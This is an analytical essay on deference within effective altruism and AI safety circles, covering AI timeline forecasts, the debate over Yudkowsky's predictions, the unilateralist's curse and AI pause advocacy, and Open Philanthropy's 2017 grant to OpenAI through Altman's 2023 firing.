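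His norm takes almost no effort to follow, and some forecasters do something similar. In 2026 one of them gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. To avoid deference cascades, the forecaster gave a figure closer to a personal view than to an all-things-considered one, but admitted that the two were hard to separate after so many conversations with other people in the field.

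### What became of the forecasts

In 2022, members associated Cotra with a median forecast of around 2040, which she had brought forward from about 2050, and Kokotajlo with a forecast of five to seven years. Forecasts have since moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. People who describe their timelines as long now often mean ten or twenty years, so specialists now consider 2040 late.

Kokotajlo, by contrast, has moved his forecast slightly later. In 2023 his median for AI that could do 99 percent of fully remote jobs was 2027. By 2026 his median for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task was 2030, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to beyond 2050. The two dates aren't strictly comparable because the milestones differ. Ege Erdil, a prominent advocate of longer timelines, put the full automation of remote work at 2045, and his estimate had moved earlier since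 2023.

Neither 2030 nor 2040 has arrived, so nobody can yet say which of the two people it was better to follow. But anyone who adopted Cotra's date in 2022 and never updated it would now hold a view that the field has largely abandoned. Cotra has since written that on timelines she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and other engineers at Redwood Research, a safety research group, and at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Anyone who defers to her on timelines is therefore now partly deferring to them. She explained that they understand the arguments as well as she does and have far more hands-on experience with the newest systems.

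### The dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

The survey recorded whom people followed, but not whether they were right to. Ben Garfinkel, also of the Centre for the Governance of AI, had raised that question a few months earlier about Yudkowsky, who was on the survey's list. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and that the most people could do was "die with dignity". In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that readers should give this estimate no more weight than they would give the estimate of any other clever person who had spent a long time on the subject. He noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it.

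His case rests on Yudkowsky's earlier predictions:

- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would cause human extinction by default.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also announced a new programming language, Flare, in very grand terms.
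- In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he predicted that a few programmers with a little computing power would find some deep insight and write an AI that could rewrite itself and rapidly transform the world. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, and AI progress since then has needed enormous amounts of both.
- By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent, on arguments that Garfinkel thought had serious gaps.

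Garfinkel's fifth example was Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments, which are meant to show from the mathematics of rational choice that a capable AI will pursue goals in a particular way. He also complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with this record. Garfinkel called the list cherry-picked and thought there was about an even chance that he would have to correct something in it. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

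Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the fullest reply. He agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident and that many people follow him too closely, but considered him one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Ngo argued that anyone who develops new ideas will get some things wrong, and that most people who haven't been wrong have avoided it by never making a large claim. He thought deferring is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had done very well by that standard because the EA community had spent a decade moving towards his position. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to follow on AI risk between 2004 and 2014, then conceded that the philosopher Nick Bostrom may have been slightly better.

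Ngo also noticed that picking authorities by calibration is biased against people who state their independent impressions in public. They will look more extreme, and be wrong more dramatically, than people who adjust towards everybody else's views before speaking. A community that uses this method may therefore end up following people who are following others. It would also punish people for doing what Aird and Lewis recommend.

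Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Garfinkel's concern with exact probabilities because funders have to divide money between causes. Work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic averts extinction only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 50 percent chance of AI catastrophe therefore halves the value of that work in averting extinction, a 95 percent chance reduces it to a twentieth, and a 99.99 percent chance reduces it to a ten-thousandth. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky's figure was 99.99 percent, but others in the discussion guessed that his considered figure was nearer 95.

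Ngo answered with a calculation in which Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind his research plans and everyone else is 10 percent sure. A funder who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence and gives the result 30 percent of the weight arrives at 0.3 × 45 + 0.7 × 10, or 20.5 percent. That is only about twice the 10 percent the funder would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two should rarely decide a grant in such an uncertain field. Shah objected that the calculation includes only how likely a person is to be right, not how much is at stake if they are, and that by the same reasoning hardly any charity could look ten times better than another.

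They came closer to agreement when Ngo proposed dividing resources between worldviews and letting each decide the matters it considers most important. Yudkowsky's outlook would then shape some of the reading given to promising new researchers, but pandemic prevention wouldn't lose all its funding. Shah accepted that his earlier figures didn't apply to this scheme. But somebody still has to set the shares, and cutting one worldview from 50 percent to 30 moves a fifth of the budget, so Garfinkel's question about how much weight Yudkowsky should have remains.

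Garfinkel later conceded that he hadn't supported his main conclusion well enough, that he should have explained how he chose his examples, and that he might have dropped the one about coherence arguments. But he stood by the claim that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is to be true, since people can be early because they are overconfident. He also pointed out that the "dignity" essay caused great alarm although it contained no substantial new argument, which suggests that readers were reacting to who had written it.

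Garfinkel's examples of failed predictions don't establish how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve, because they leave out his successful predictions. They do give a good reason to discount his near-certainty, since he also predicted in 1999 that a new technology would soon kill everyone unless a few people acted in time. Ngo's best points concern Yudkowsky's ideas, which a reader can consistently take seriously while distrusting his probability estimates.

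### The argument that these people have earned trust

By 2026, people who had worried about AI early could point to a good deal of evidence that they had been right. A former journalist who attended a large EA conference in 2015 warned afterward in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement from helping poor people and animals. He now says he was obviously wrong. The people he met there included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded Redwood Research. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and he concludes that those institutions are worse at prediction than he thought. He now trusts the people who foresaw transformative AI "much, much more", and he works for Coefficient Giving, which has funded many of them.

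He credits them with being open to the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not with any particular estimate of the danger. He also cites predictions about AI in 2025 that Cotra and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, made at the end of 2024. He judges these very accurate, apart from underestimating how much money AI companies would earn.

*Effective altruism has very good epistemics* (2026) goes further and suggests treating even a remark in a talk by MacAskill or Ord as an expert's considered conclusion. The blogger who wrote it had recently joined the research group Forethought. He used to wonder whether anyone had properly vetted the movement's main ideas, but he has since met its leading thinkers and is now confident that somebody did. He also lists what the movement got right before most people, including the importance of AI and the danger of a major pandemic, and says it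 rejects convenient falsehoods, such as the claim that AI uses alarming amounts of water.

Commenters objected that some of these successes weren't predictions. Longtermism, for instance, is largely a commitment to certain values, so adopting it can't show that members reason well. Clara Torres Latorre complained that people in the movement put invented numbers into a simple model and present the result as a forecast. Her example was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. 80,000 Hours made it the subject of the first video on a new channel. Another commenter thought the video relied far too heavily on the authors' standing as experts, given that they pushed their dates back within months, but credited them for revising openly. A co-author has explained that Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and 2028 by publication.

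A sceptic who replied to the former journalist agreed that the AI safety community had been right about the speed of AI progress, and called that a huge update. But he doubted that its work had made AI safer, since companies have their own reasons to want reliable products. A second commenter said early safety advocates might have made things worse by getting future company founders interested in AI, which would have started the race sooner. Defenders pointed to government AI safety institutes, independent testing of models and Redwood's research on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy.

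The list of successes has the same weakness as Garfinkel's list of failures, because both were compiled in hindsight. Still, taking AI seriously in 2015 was a risky and unpopular judgement on a very large question, and the people who made it deserve a hearing when they next say something strange. That judgement is much weaker evidence that they are right about which AI company to support or what to tell the public, questions on which they have often disagreed with one another.

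## Holding back when peers disagree: the unilateralist's curse

Another argument for deference concerns what to do rather than what to believe: people should sometimes hold back when their peers think an act is a mistake, even if they still believe the peers are wrong. It applies when several people can each take, alone, a step that affects everyone. If they all mean well and act on their own judgement, the person who most overestimates the value of the step tends to take it, so it happens too often. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2013 working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, described this problem, and Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg published the full argument in 2016 as *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

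One of their examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done this in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting and reportedly said they could do little harm. Their descendants ruined large areas of farmland.

### The model

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. The winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because every other bidder valued the item less, as Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

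Suppose N people can each launch a project whose true value to the world is V. Nobody knows V. Each person sees V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the result is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, the chance that a given person goes ahead is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose the project is harmful, with V = −1, and the errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A person will launch it only if their error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 0.16. With five people, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84⁵, or 0.42, so the chance that somebody launches it is 0.58. The chance of a launch rises to 0.82 with ten people and 0.97 with twenty.

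Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. A larger group still does worse because its most optimistic member decides, whereas in Condorcet's jury theorem a larger group does better because the majority decides.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" for situations where any member of a group can launch or block a project alone. Under this principle, a member acting for the common good should become less likely to do either, by just enough that the group's bias would disappear if everyone did the same. They suggest several ways to achieve this.

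The simplest remedy is for people to talk before acting and pool their evidence. That may settle the matter, but it can be slow, the people involved may not know of one another, and sometimes the information is itself dangerous to share, as with instructions for making a pathogen. People may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

People can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. Each asks what the project would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably, much as a careful bidder bids less than their own estimate of an item's value. In the paper's example, the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in people's estimates. A person alone should act on any positive estimate, but two people should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four people an estimate above 1. For four people facing the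 harmful project worth −1, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that anybody launches it from about 50 percent to 9 percent. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, criticises informal discussions for treating the curse as a problem for everyone, including people who already allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation in practice.

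Their remaining suggestion is to "comply in action, defy in thought", letting the group decide while keeping one's own opinion. People can follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or, if a vote is impossible, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though groups are unlikely to adopt that rule. American microbiologists took a more practical approach in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

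Under the assumptions of the worked case, the choice of rule makes a large difference to a group of five:

| Who decides | Harmful project (−1) goes ahead | Beneficial project (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can launch it alone | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone can block it | Almost 0% | 42% |

### What the argument assumes

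The last row of the table shows the curse in reverse, where any one person can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A community that expects people to consult before acting can create the same problem by accident. If someone who wants to speak in public first needs approval from each of five senior colleagues, a statement worth making will go ahead less than half the time.

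The model also assumes that everyone has the same goal. A colleague who opposes a protest because they might lose their job or their access to a company isn't estimating the protest's value to the common good. When Richard Ngo urged advocates on the EA Forum to look for ways to reduce the downsides of their advocacy, a reader asked him to disclose his conflict of interest, and he agreed to add it to the post (Ngo, in *Richard Ngo’s Shortform*). His advice may still have been right, but readers had reason to want to know about the conflict.

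The worked case also assumes that people's errors are independent. If all five people made the same error, they would all launch the harmful project or all hold back, and the chance of a launch would be 16 percent regardless of the group's size. A group whose members think alike therefore needs to correct less for the curse.

Copying also changes what a dissenter should conclude from disagreement. Suppose a project is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and each person has an 84 percent chance of judging correctly whether it is good or bad. One person favours it and four oppose it. If all five judged separately, the odds are about 149 to 1 that the project is harmful, and the dissenter should hold back. But if the four took their view from one adviser, they count as one opinion, which cancels out the dissenter's and returns the odds to even. The dissenter sees four opponents in both cases,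 and so has reason to ask each of them how they reached their view.

The EA Forum's reference entry on the curse lists, among the remedies, a norm of deferring to other members' "beliefs or actions". Deferring in action is enough to lift the curse. If members also adopt the majority's beliefs, the next person who consults them learns less, so deference can destroy the evidence that makes conformity reasonable. Action and belief are harder to separate when the disputed act is a public statement, because complying means staying silent, and others may take the silence for agreement.

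It also matters whom one counts as a peer. Counting only people able to act may leave out those who decided long ago that the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means to carry it out. Counting only experts leaves out other people who would bear the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues discuss these problems without settling them.

They also concede that the principle might have done badly in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with his clearance presumably thought it wrong. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority. The second reply limits their proposal, as they acknowledge, because conformity makes matters worse in a group that is already too reluctant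 to act. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its criticism on the concession about the past. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as the principle requires.

### Public advocacy about AI

Some members of these communities have cited the curse as a reason for caution about public protest. After an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, a Forum post, *Why aren’t we engaging in direct action (including civil disobedience) to pause*, proposed pickets, roadblocks and sabotage of computing equipment. A commenter said this could be a "unilateralist-curse-type situation". The commenter explained that if many LessWrong users considered blockading OpenAI's offices, most might conclude that it would antagonise the company's engineers or make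 AI safety look crazy, but a small minority could do it anyway. The commenter advised coordinating with a larger group and listening to its arguments before acting. The commenter thought protests against fossil fuel companies were different, because experts already agree that carbon emissions are harmful and one more protest is unlikely to set the tone for the whole cause.

That is a fair use of the argument, since early protests could affect how people see everyone in the field. But the majority in the example was hypothetical, and the commenter didn't ask how many of its members had thought about protest for themselves.

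Much of the resistance to public campaigning had other grounds. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) gives the best-known account. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, had found that people who feared extinction from AI wanted to avoid speeding it up but dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down. She agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Some people thought that campaigning to slow AI would be "defecting" against researchers at AI companies, who were their friends and whose goodwill they considered useful for safety. She also noticed a "can't do attitude" among people who treated enormous technical problems as a challenge but saw political obstacles as a reason to give up. She warned that she had seen only a small part of a large community.

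Grace answered that AI researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that the median researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 percent, so asking them to be cautious was a form of cooperation. Grace added that people who worry that companies might retaliate should call that a fear of punishment and not a moral objection.

She also doubted that slowing down would simply let someone worse win. In one of her games, two players have ten units each and can spend one unit to build AI. If either builds, there is a 50 percent chance that both players lose their ten units. If they survive, a lone builder takes the other player's ten. If neither builds, both get 0. Building alone has an expected payoff of −1, so a player who expects the other to hold back should hold back too. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −6 for building as well and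 −10 for holding back. Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who can reassure each other have no reason to race. She made up the numbers, and a lower risk of disaster would turn the game back into an ordinary arms race.

Her essay never mentions the unilateralist's curse. The essay is good evidence that some people avoided the subject, but not that they avoided it because they thought their peers should decide. The curse could equally support her side, because the most optimistic group can also build dangerous AI alone. Anyone who uses the curse to argue against a protest should also apply it to decisions such as the founding of Anthropic.

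By September 2023 the subject was no longer taboo, and the EA Forum held a debate on it, collected in *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, argued that AI safety had relied on influence inside companies and governments because the public used to dismiss AI risk as science fiction, and that it no longer needed to. She cited a poll in which 58 percent of American adults supported a six-month pause. People had often told her that one group's protests would harm everyone working on safety. She replied that in animal welfare one group could campaign against the meat company Tyson while another welcomed its investment in cultured meat, and that radical groups could make moderate ones seem more reasonable.

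Commenters worried about making AI a partisan issue, and one asked whether Microsoft executives would have signed a public statement on AI risk if protests had begun earlier. Nora Belrose objected to the pause itself, arguing that illegal labs in the countries that paused would train their models on hardware abroad, according to *Holly Elmore*, a wiki page that reprints parts of Scott Alexander's summary of the debate. Someone could accept these predictions without thinking that anybody should defer.

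The claim that members were waiting for senior people's approval is mostly an inference by critics. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore told a commenter "You wouldn't be waiting for Carl's permission", meaning the researcher Carl Shulman. The commenter had cited Shulman as someone who thought a pause would increase the risk, and had quoted his reasons: a pause would achieve more later, when more was at stake, and a voluntary one now might waste the chance. Elmore answered that Shulman had told her he opposed only unilateral pauses. Both treated Shulman's opinion as important, but the exchange doesn't show that anybody had asked his permission.

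Other explanations are at least as plausible. The curator who featured *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy* on LessWrong suspected that many of the site's users find advocacy distasteful, and thought much of this distaste was bias. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that for years deliberately excluded the public and worked in private. Someone who dislikes protests, enjoys technical research and knows people at the companies has reasons to stay quiet even if they have never heard of the curse.

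### The case for consulting first

Bostrom and colleagues ask dissenters for enough restraint to offset the bias, not for silence. The amount depends on the group and the act. Releasing a dangerous pathogen's genome cannot be undone, so one objection from a well-informed colleague should count for a lot. A peaceful protest usually does less lasting damage. If Grace was right about the taboo, her part of the community was already biased against campaigning, and more conformity would have strengthened that bias.

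Asking for advice can still prevent mistakes, as a dispute over a protest at OpenAI in February 2024 illustrates. Elmore's announcement said that OpenAI had removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy and then taken the Pentagon as a client. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project*, Mikhail Samin (2024) objected that OpenAI's known work for the Pentagon consisted of open-source cybersecurity and talks about preventing suicide among veterans, and that the policy still prohibited developing weapons. He had warned Elmore privately in late January that readers without this context might be misled. The day after the protest, three participants told him they were surprised to learn what the work was.

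Elmore had corrected a separate error, where she confused the usage policy with OpenAI's charter, and she denied intending to deceive anyone. She explained that she and her proofreaders knew the subject too well to notice how a newcomer would read the announcement. Their errors were correlated, so having several proofreaders was little better than having one. A single reader from outside the campaign might have helped more.

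Samin wanted "stronger norms around unilateral actions". Elmore replied that her organisation, PauseAI US, was not an EA organisation and didn't need the movement's approval. Samin's evidence makes a much stronger case for checking facts with outsiders than for giving anyone a veto. He thought the protest had otherwise gone mostly well, and said he would have had no complaint if the organisers had returned to their original, more general message.

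## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI

A large foundation can reshape a small field when just two people agree. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director. It was the largest grant Open Philanthropy had made at that point, apart from money for GiveWell's top charities. People in the community have since called it possibly the funder's best grant and possibly a major blunder.

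Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges. They wanted to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely.

### The funder's reasoning

Open Philanthropy made its public case for the grant in *OpenAI general support* (2017). OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support. Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work, and Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership and relatively little from the money.

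Open Philanthropy thought that work on AI risk would matter most if AI transformed the world within 20 years. In that case, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leading organisations trying to build such AI. By working closely with one of them, it hoped to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), win that research more respect among AI scientists, and learn enough to react well to whatever happened. It doubted that anyone could plan in detail more than ten years ahead, so it preferred being well placed to respond over committing to a particular research programme.

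Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. Its list of sources includes *Should AI be open*, a critical Slate Star Codex essay republished by the Future of Life Institute. The essay argues that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly but is dangerous if AI passes quickly from below human ability to far above it. By 2017 Open Philanthropy believed that OpenAI had moved towards its own view. Emails that OpenAI published in 2024, after Musk sued it, support this. In one from January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, told the others that it would make sense to become less open as they came closer to building AI.

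Open Philanthropy expected the size of the grant to surprise readers and wrote that explaining its full thinking would be "prohibitively difficult". It did say that it was willing to spend a lot on a small chance of a very large effect, and that OpenAI had enough other money not to become dependent on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) records a grant to MIRI that October of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of the OpenAI grant.

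The main text of Open Philanthropy's grant write-up doesn't discuss whether the grant might help OpenAI build dangerous AI sooner. Open Philanthropy expected AI progress to be good for society overall, and may have thought $30 million was too little to matter next to $1 billion in pledges. But a reader worried about this risk couldn't tell whether Open Philanthropy had dismissed it or never considered it.

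Open Philanthropy disclosed personal ties at the end of the write-up. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy deserves credit for publishing this, but the ties weaken its case, because it had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as leaders, and two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It had also talked to other AI labs and to safety organisations, but didn't report what they advised.

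Open Philanthropy deliberately relied on experts. In its *GiveWell San Francisco Research Event June 6, 2017* (2017), Karnofsky said that he and Tuna gave final approval to grants, and that neither was an expert in the subjects they funded. He wanted about half of each programme officer's grants, by value, to convince the two of them. Another 40 percent only had to seem like they might make sense to someone who knew more, and the last 10 percent did not have to make sense to them at all. He also planned to ask the technical advisers, "the people we trust most", how good the field's safety research was.

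### Hoffman's objections and the replies

The most sustained criticism came from Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), he argued that the organisation was harmful whether or not its research led towards superintelligence. If it did, DeepMind would have been safer without a close rival, because a lab with a comfortable lead can stop and check its work, while labs that fear each other have a reason to skip safety steps. Publishing results also helps more competitors catch up. If the research didn't lead towards superintelligence, OpenAI would draw money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from the groups working on the real problem. Hoffman thought the second possibility more likely, which now looks wrong. His fear of a race has more support, since Google hurried to release a competitor after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022.

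This is an argument against OpenAI's existence, but OpenAI already existed, so someone who accepted the whole argument could still want a cautious person on the board. Hoffman saw this, but he doubted that joining a dangerous project to restrain it is often a good strategy.

In *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (2017), Hoffman questioned Open Philanthropy's claim to know better. GiveWell had earned trust by examining charities carefully. Its founders relied on that trust to fund projects whose results were harder to measure, and then to buy a say in an organisation they hadn't built. Hoffman compared this to borrowing more and more on the strength of earlier loans, because as far as he knew nobody had checked whether GiveWell's predictions came true. His example was VillageReach, a charity that helped deliver vaccines in Mozambique. GiveWell later doubted its original estimate of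 the charity's impact, but still counted the more than $2 million it had directed to it as part of its own success.

Hoffman asked why, if OpenAI needed a safety-minded director, Open Philanthropy hadn't bought the seat for Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He found it worrying that the money went to an organisation where Karnofsky's future brother-in-law was a leading researcher, although he said this wouldn't have troubled him if the grant had otherwise been clearly a good idea. He also agreed with Open Philanthropy about the dangers of openness and thought Karnofsky's presence might make OpenAI slightly better.

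Some people considered the board seat cheap at 3 percent of the money pledged to OpenAI. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, replied that the low price was the problem, because if OpenAI didn't need the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously the support of a respected funder of AI safety. He predicted that a year later, someone new to the field would see Open Philanthropy funding both OpenAI and its natural critics, hear no complaint from any of them, and conclude that everybody approved. This would be an information cascade, in which people mistake one funder's decision for the agreement of a whole field.

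Readers offered other explanations for the grant. OpenAI may have wanted Karnofsky's advice and charged for the board seat so that it could refuse other organisations more easily. Little of the pledged $1 billion may have arrived, which would make $30 million valuable, or the grant may have been a trial that both sides might extend. One reader couldn't think of anybody who trusted OpenAI more because of Open Philanthropy's support. Another objected that Hoffman gave no evidence for treating a grant to one organisation as a snub to the rest.

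Hoffman answered that if the money mattered to OpenAI, the funder was enlarging an organisation that increased the danger, and if it didn't, the funder was offering its reputation instead. This is a good argument, but it leaves open whether Karnofsky could achieve enough on the board to justify the grant in either case.

### How closely the community examined the grant

Hoffman's posts criticizing the grant drew long discussions within weeks. But a commenter on *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* said they had seen the grant discussed on Hacker News and Reddit but "not much" on LessWrong, where one would expect the closest interest. Much of the thread that followed was about other topics, including whether AI researchers had reason to fear violence from people worried about AI. On the EA Forum, the replies to Hoffman were mostly about GiveWell and a new set of donation funds.

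The people who defended the grant in the comments on Hoffman's post about the board seat said they had no inside information, so they were constructing reasons the funder might have had. Hoffman was struck by how readily people credited Open Philanthropy with secret plans, often incompatible ones. If readers supply a good reason for every puzzling decision, the funder can't lose their trust by making a bad one, even though it's reasonable to assume that competent people have reasons for what they do. A Forum commenter who defended GiveWell admitted they had never thought to ask whether GiveWell audited its own results, and doubted they were unusual in this.

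Some people also seem to have disagreed in private. Hoffman said he had talked to many people concerned about AI risk and found none who would defend OpenAI's founding idea as their own opinion, although they often tried to construct a case for it. One reader thanked him for writing what many people were presumably thinking, and suggested that Musk's status made others uncomfortable about calling OpenAI a mistake. These people seem to have stayed quiet out of trust in the decision-makers, without adopting the decision-makers' beliefs. This impression is based on only a few comments, since nobody appears to have surveyed the community about the grant at the time.

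Outsiders would have found it hard to check the reasoning behind the grant. In Wiblin and Harris's *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), an 80,000 Hours interview that covered the OpenAI grant among other topics, Karnofsky explained that GiveWell looks for charities whose whole case it can publish, while Open Philanthropy looked for risky projects whose case took a great deal of discussion, expertise and trust to understand. Robert Wiblin said that Good Ventures was his employer's largest funder, but that he didn't think this had changed the interview. Karnofsky repeated a joke that someone who becomes a philanthropist never tells a bad joke again, because everyone laughs regardless. He worried that people's reluctance to criticise him could lead him into mistakes he would never hear about.

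### The board seat and the safety staff

Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. People who knew about his work there have described it only in general terms. One EA Forum commenter, who had reread correspondence from 2016 and spoken to Karnofsky, wrote that Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to spend time on them. Another recalled hearing Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, say that the seat had led to good changes which a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. Both accounts may be accurate, but readers can't verify them.

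OpenAI did employ people who worked on safety. At the June 2017 event, Karnofsky praised a recent paper whose main authors were his technical advisers. The researchers taught a simulated figure to do a back flip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a back flip. Researchers later used the same method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make language models follow instructions, which helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT. The work therefore advanced both safety and commercial AI. The paper appeared only three months after the grant, so the grant is unlikely to have contributed much to it.

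In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise more money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept control of the company, and OpenAI capped investors' returns. The change made a board seat more important, because board members now controlled a company in which investors had put a great deal of money. Emails from Musk's lawsuit show that the founders were already negotiating over a for-profit company in 2017, within months of Karnofsky's appointment.

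Many safety researchers later left OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, and Christiano left to start his own research group. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. One Forum user thought this alone showed that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2 times a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, a fifth of its 2023 level would be less than a thousandth of its 2027 level.

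OpenAI disbanded the team after less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power. A commentator in Lawfare noted that both men could have moved to equally prestigious work on more capable AI, and called closing the team "wildly irresponsible" for a company that had recently described its work as an existential threat. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler had also left, after four years of working on safety at OpenAI. He called the race to build human-level AI "a very risky gamble" and said that no lab had solved alignment. The grant may have made OpenAI more careful for a time, but these people still left.

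### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board in 2021. Tasha McCauley, a director since 2018, also served on the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. The grant terms Open Philanthropy published covered only Karnofsky's seat, so it's debatable how far the grant explains who sat on the board after him.

On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six members (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora) dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Among them was Sutskever, who regretted his vote. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

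Many people in the AI industry saw the firing as an effective altruist plot. A commenter on the Forum answered that misleading the board was reason enough to dismiss a chief executive, and that D'Angelo, whose vote the others needed, had no known connection to the movement. Another replied that by the time Sutskever changed sides, both camps were treating the conflict as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety.

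Toner later said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm that investigated for the new board attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

Sutskever's testimony in Musk's lawsuit fits the explanation that the directors fired Altman because they didn't trust him. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and that much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but waited until the board no longer had a majority friendly to Altman, so the board's composition mattered a great deal. He also testified that after the firing the directors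 discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI, which he opposed.

The crisis showed that a board can do little without the support of staff and investors. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run the company if most of its employees were ready to follow him to Microsoft.

### Whether the grant was a mistake

The strongest criticism today is that the grant lent credibility to a company that then sped up the AI race. One defender on the Forum thought it was perhaps the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, but said its main drawback was its implicit endorsement of OpenAI, which could have led effective altruists to work there. He thought people with effective altruist motives might have brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. He added that the grant wasn't the reason most of them joined, and guessed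 that their presence had been good overall because they gained influence and did safety work. Both guesses are very uncertain, but together they imply that the grant's effect on people's careers could matter far more than the $30 million.

Others argue that the grant changed little. It amounted to 3 percent of Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI and a far smaller share of later investments. The commenter who had reread the 2016 correspondence thought that without the grant, OpenAI would have survived, raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. He hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI slightly. He recalled Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with no pressure.

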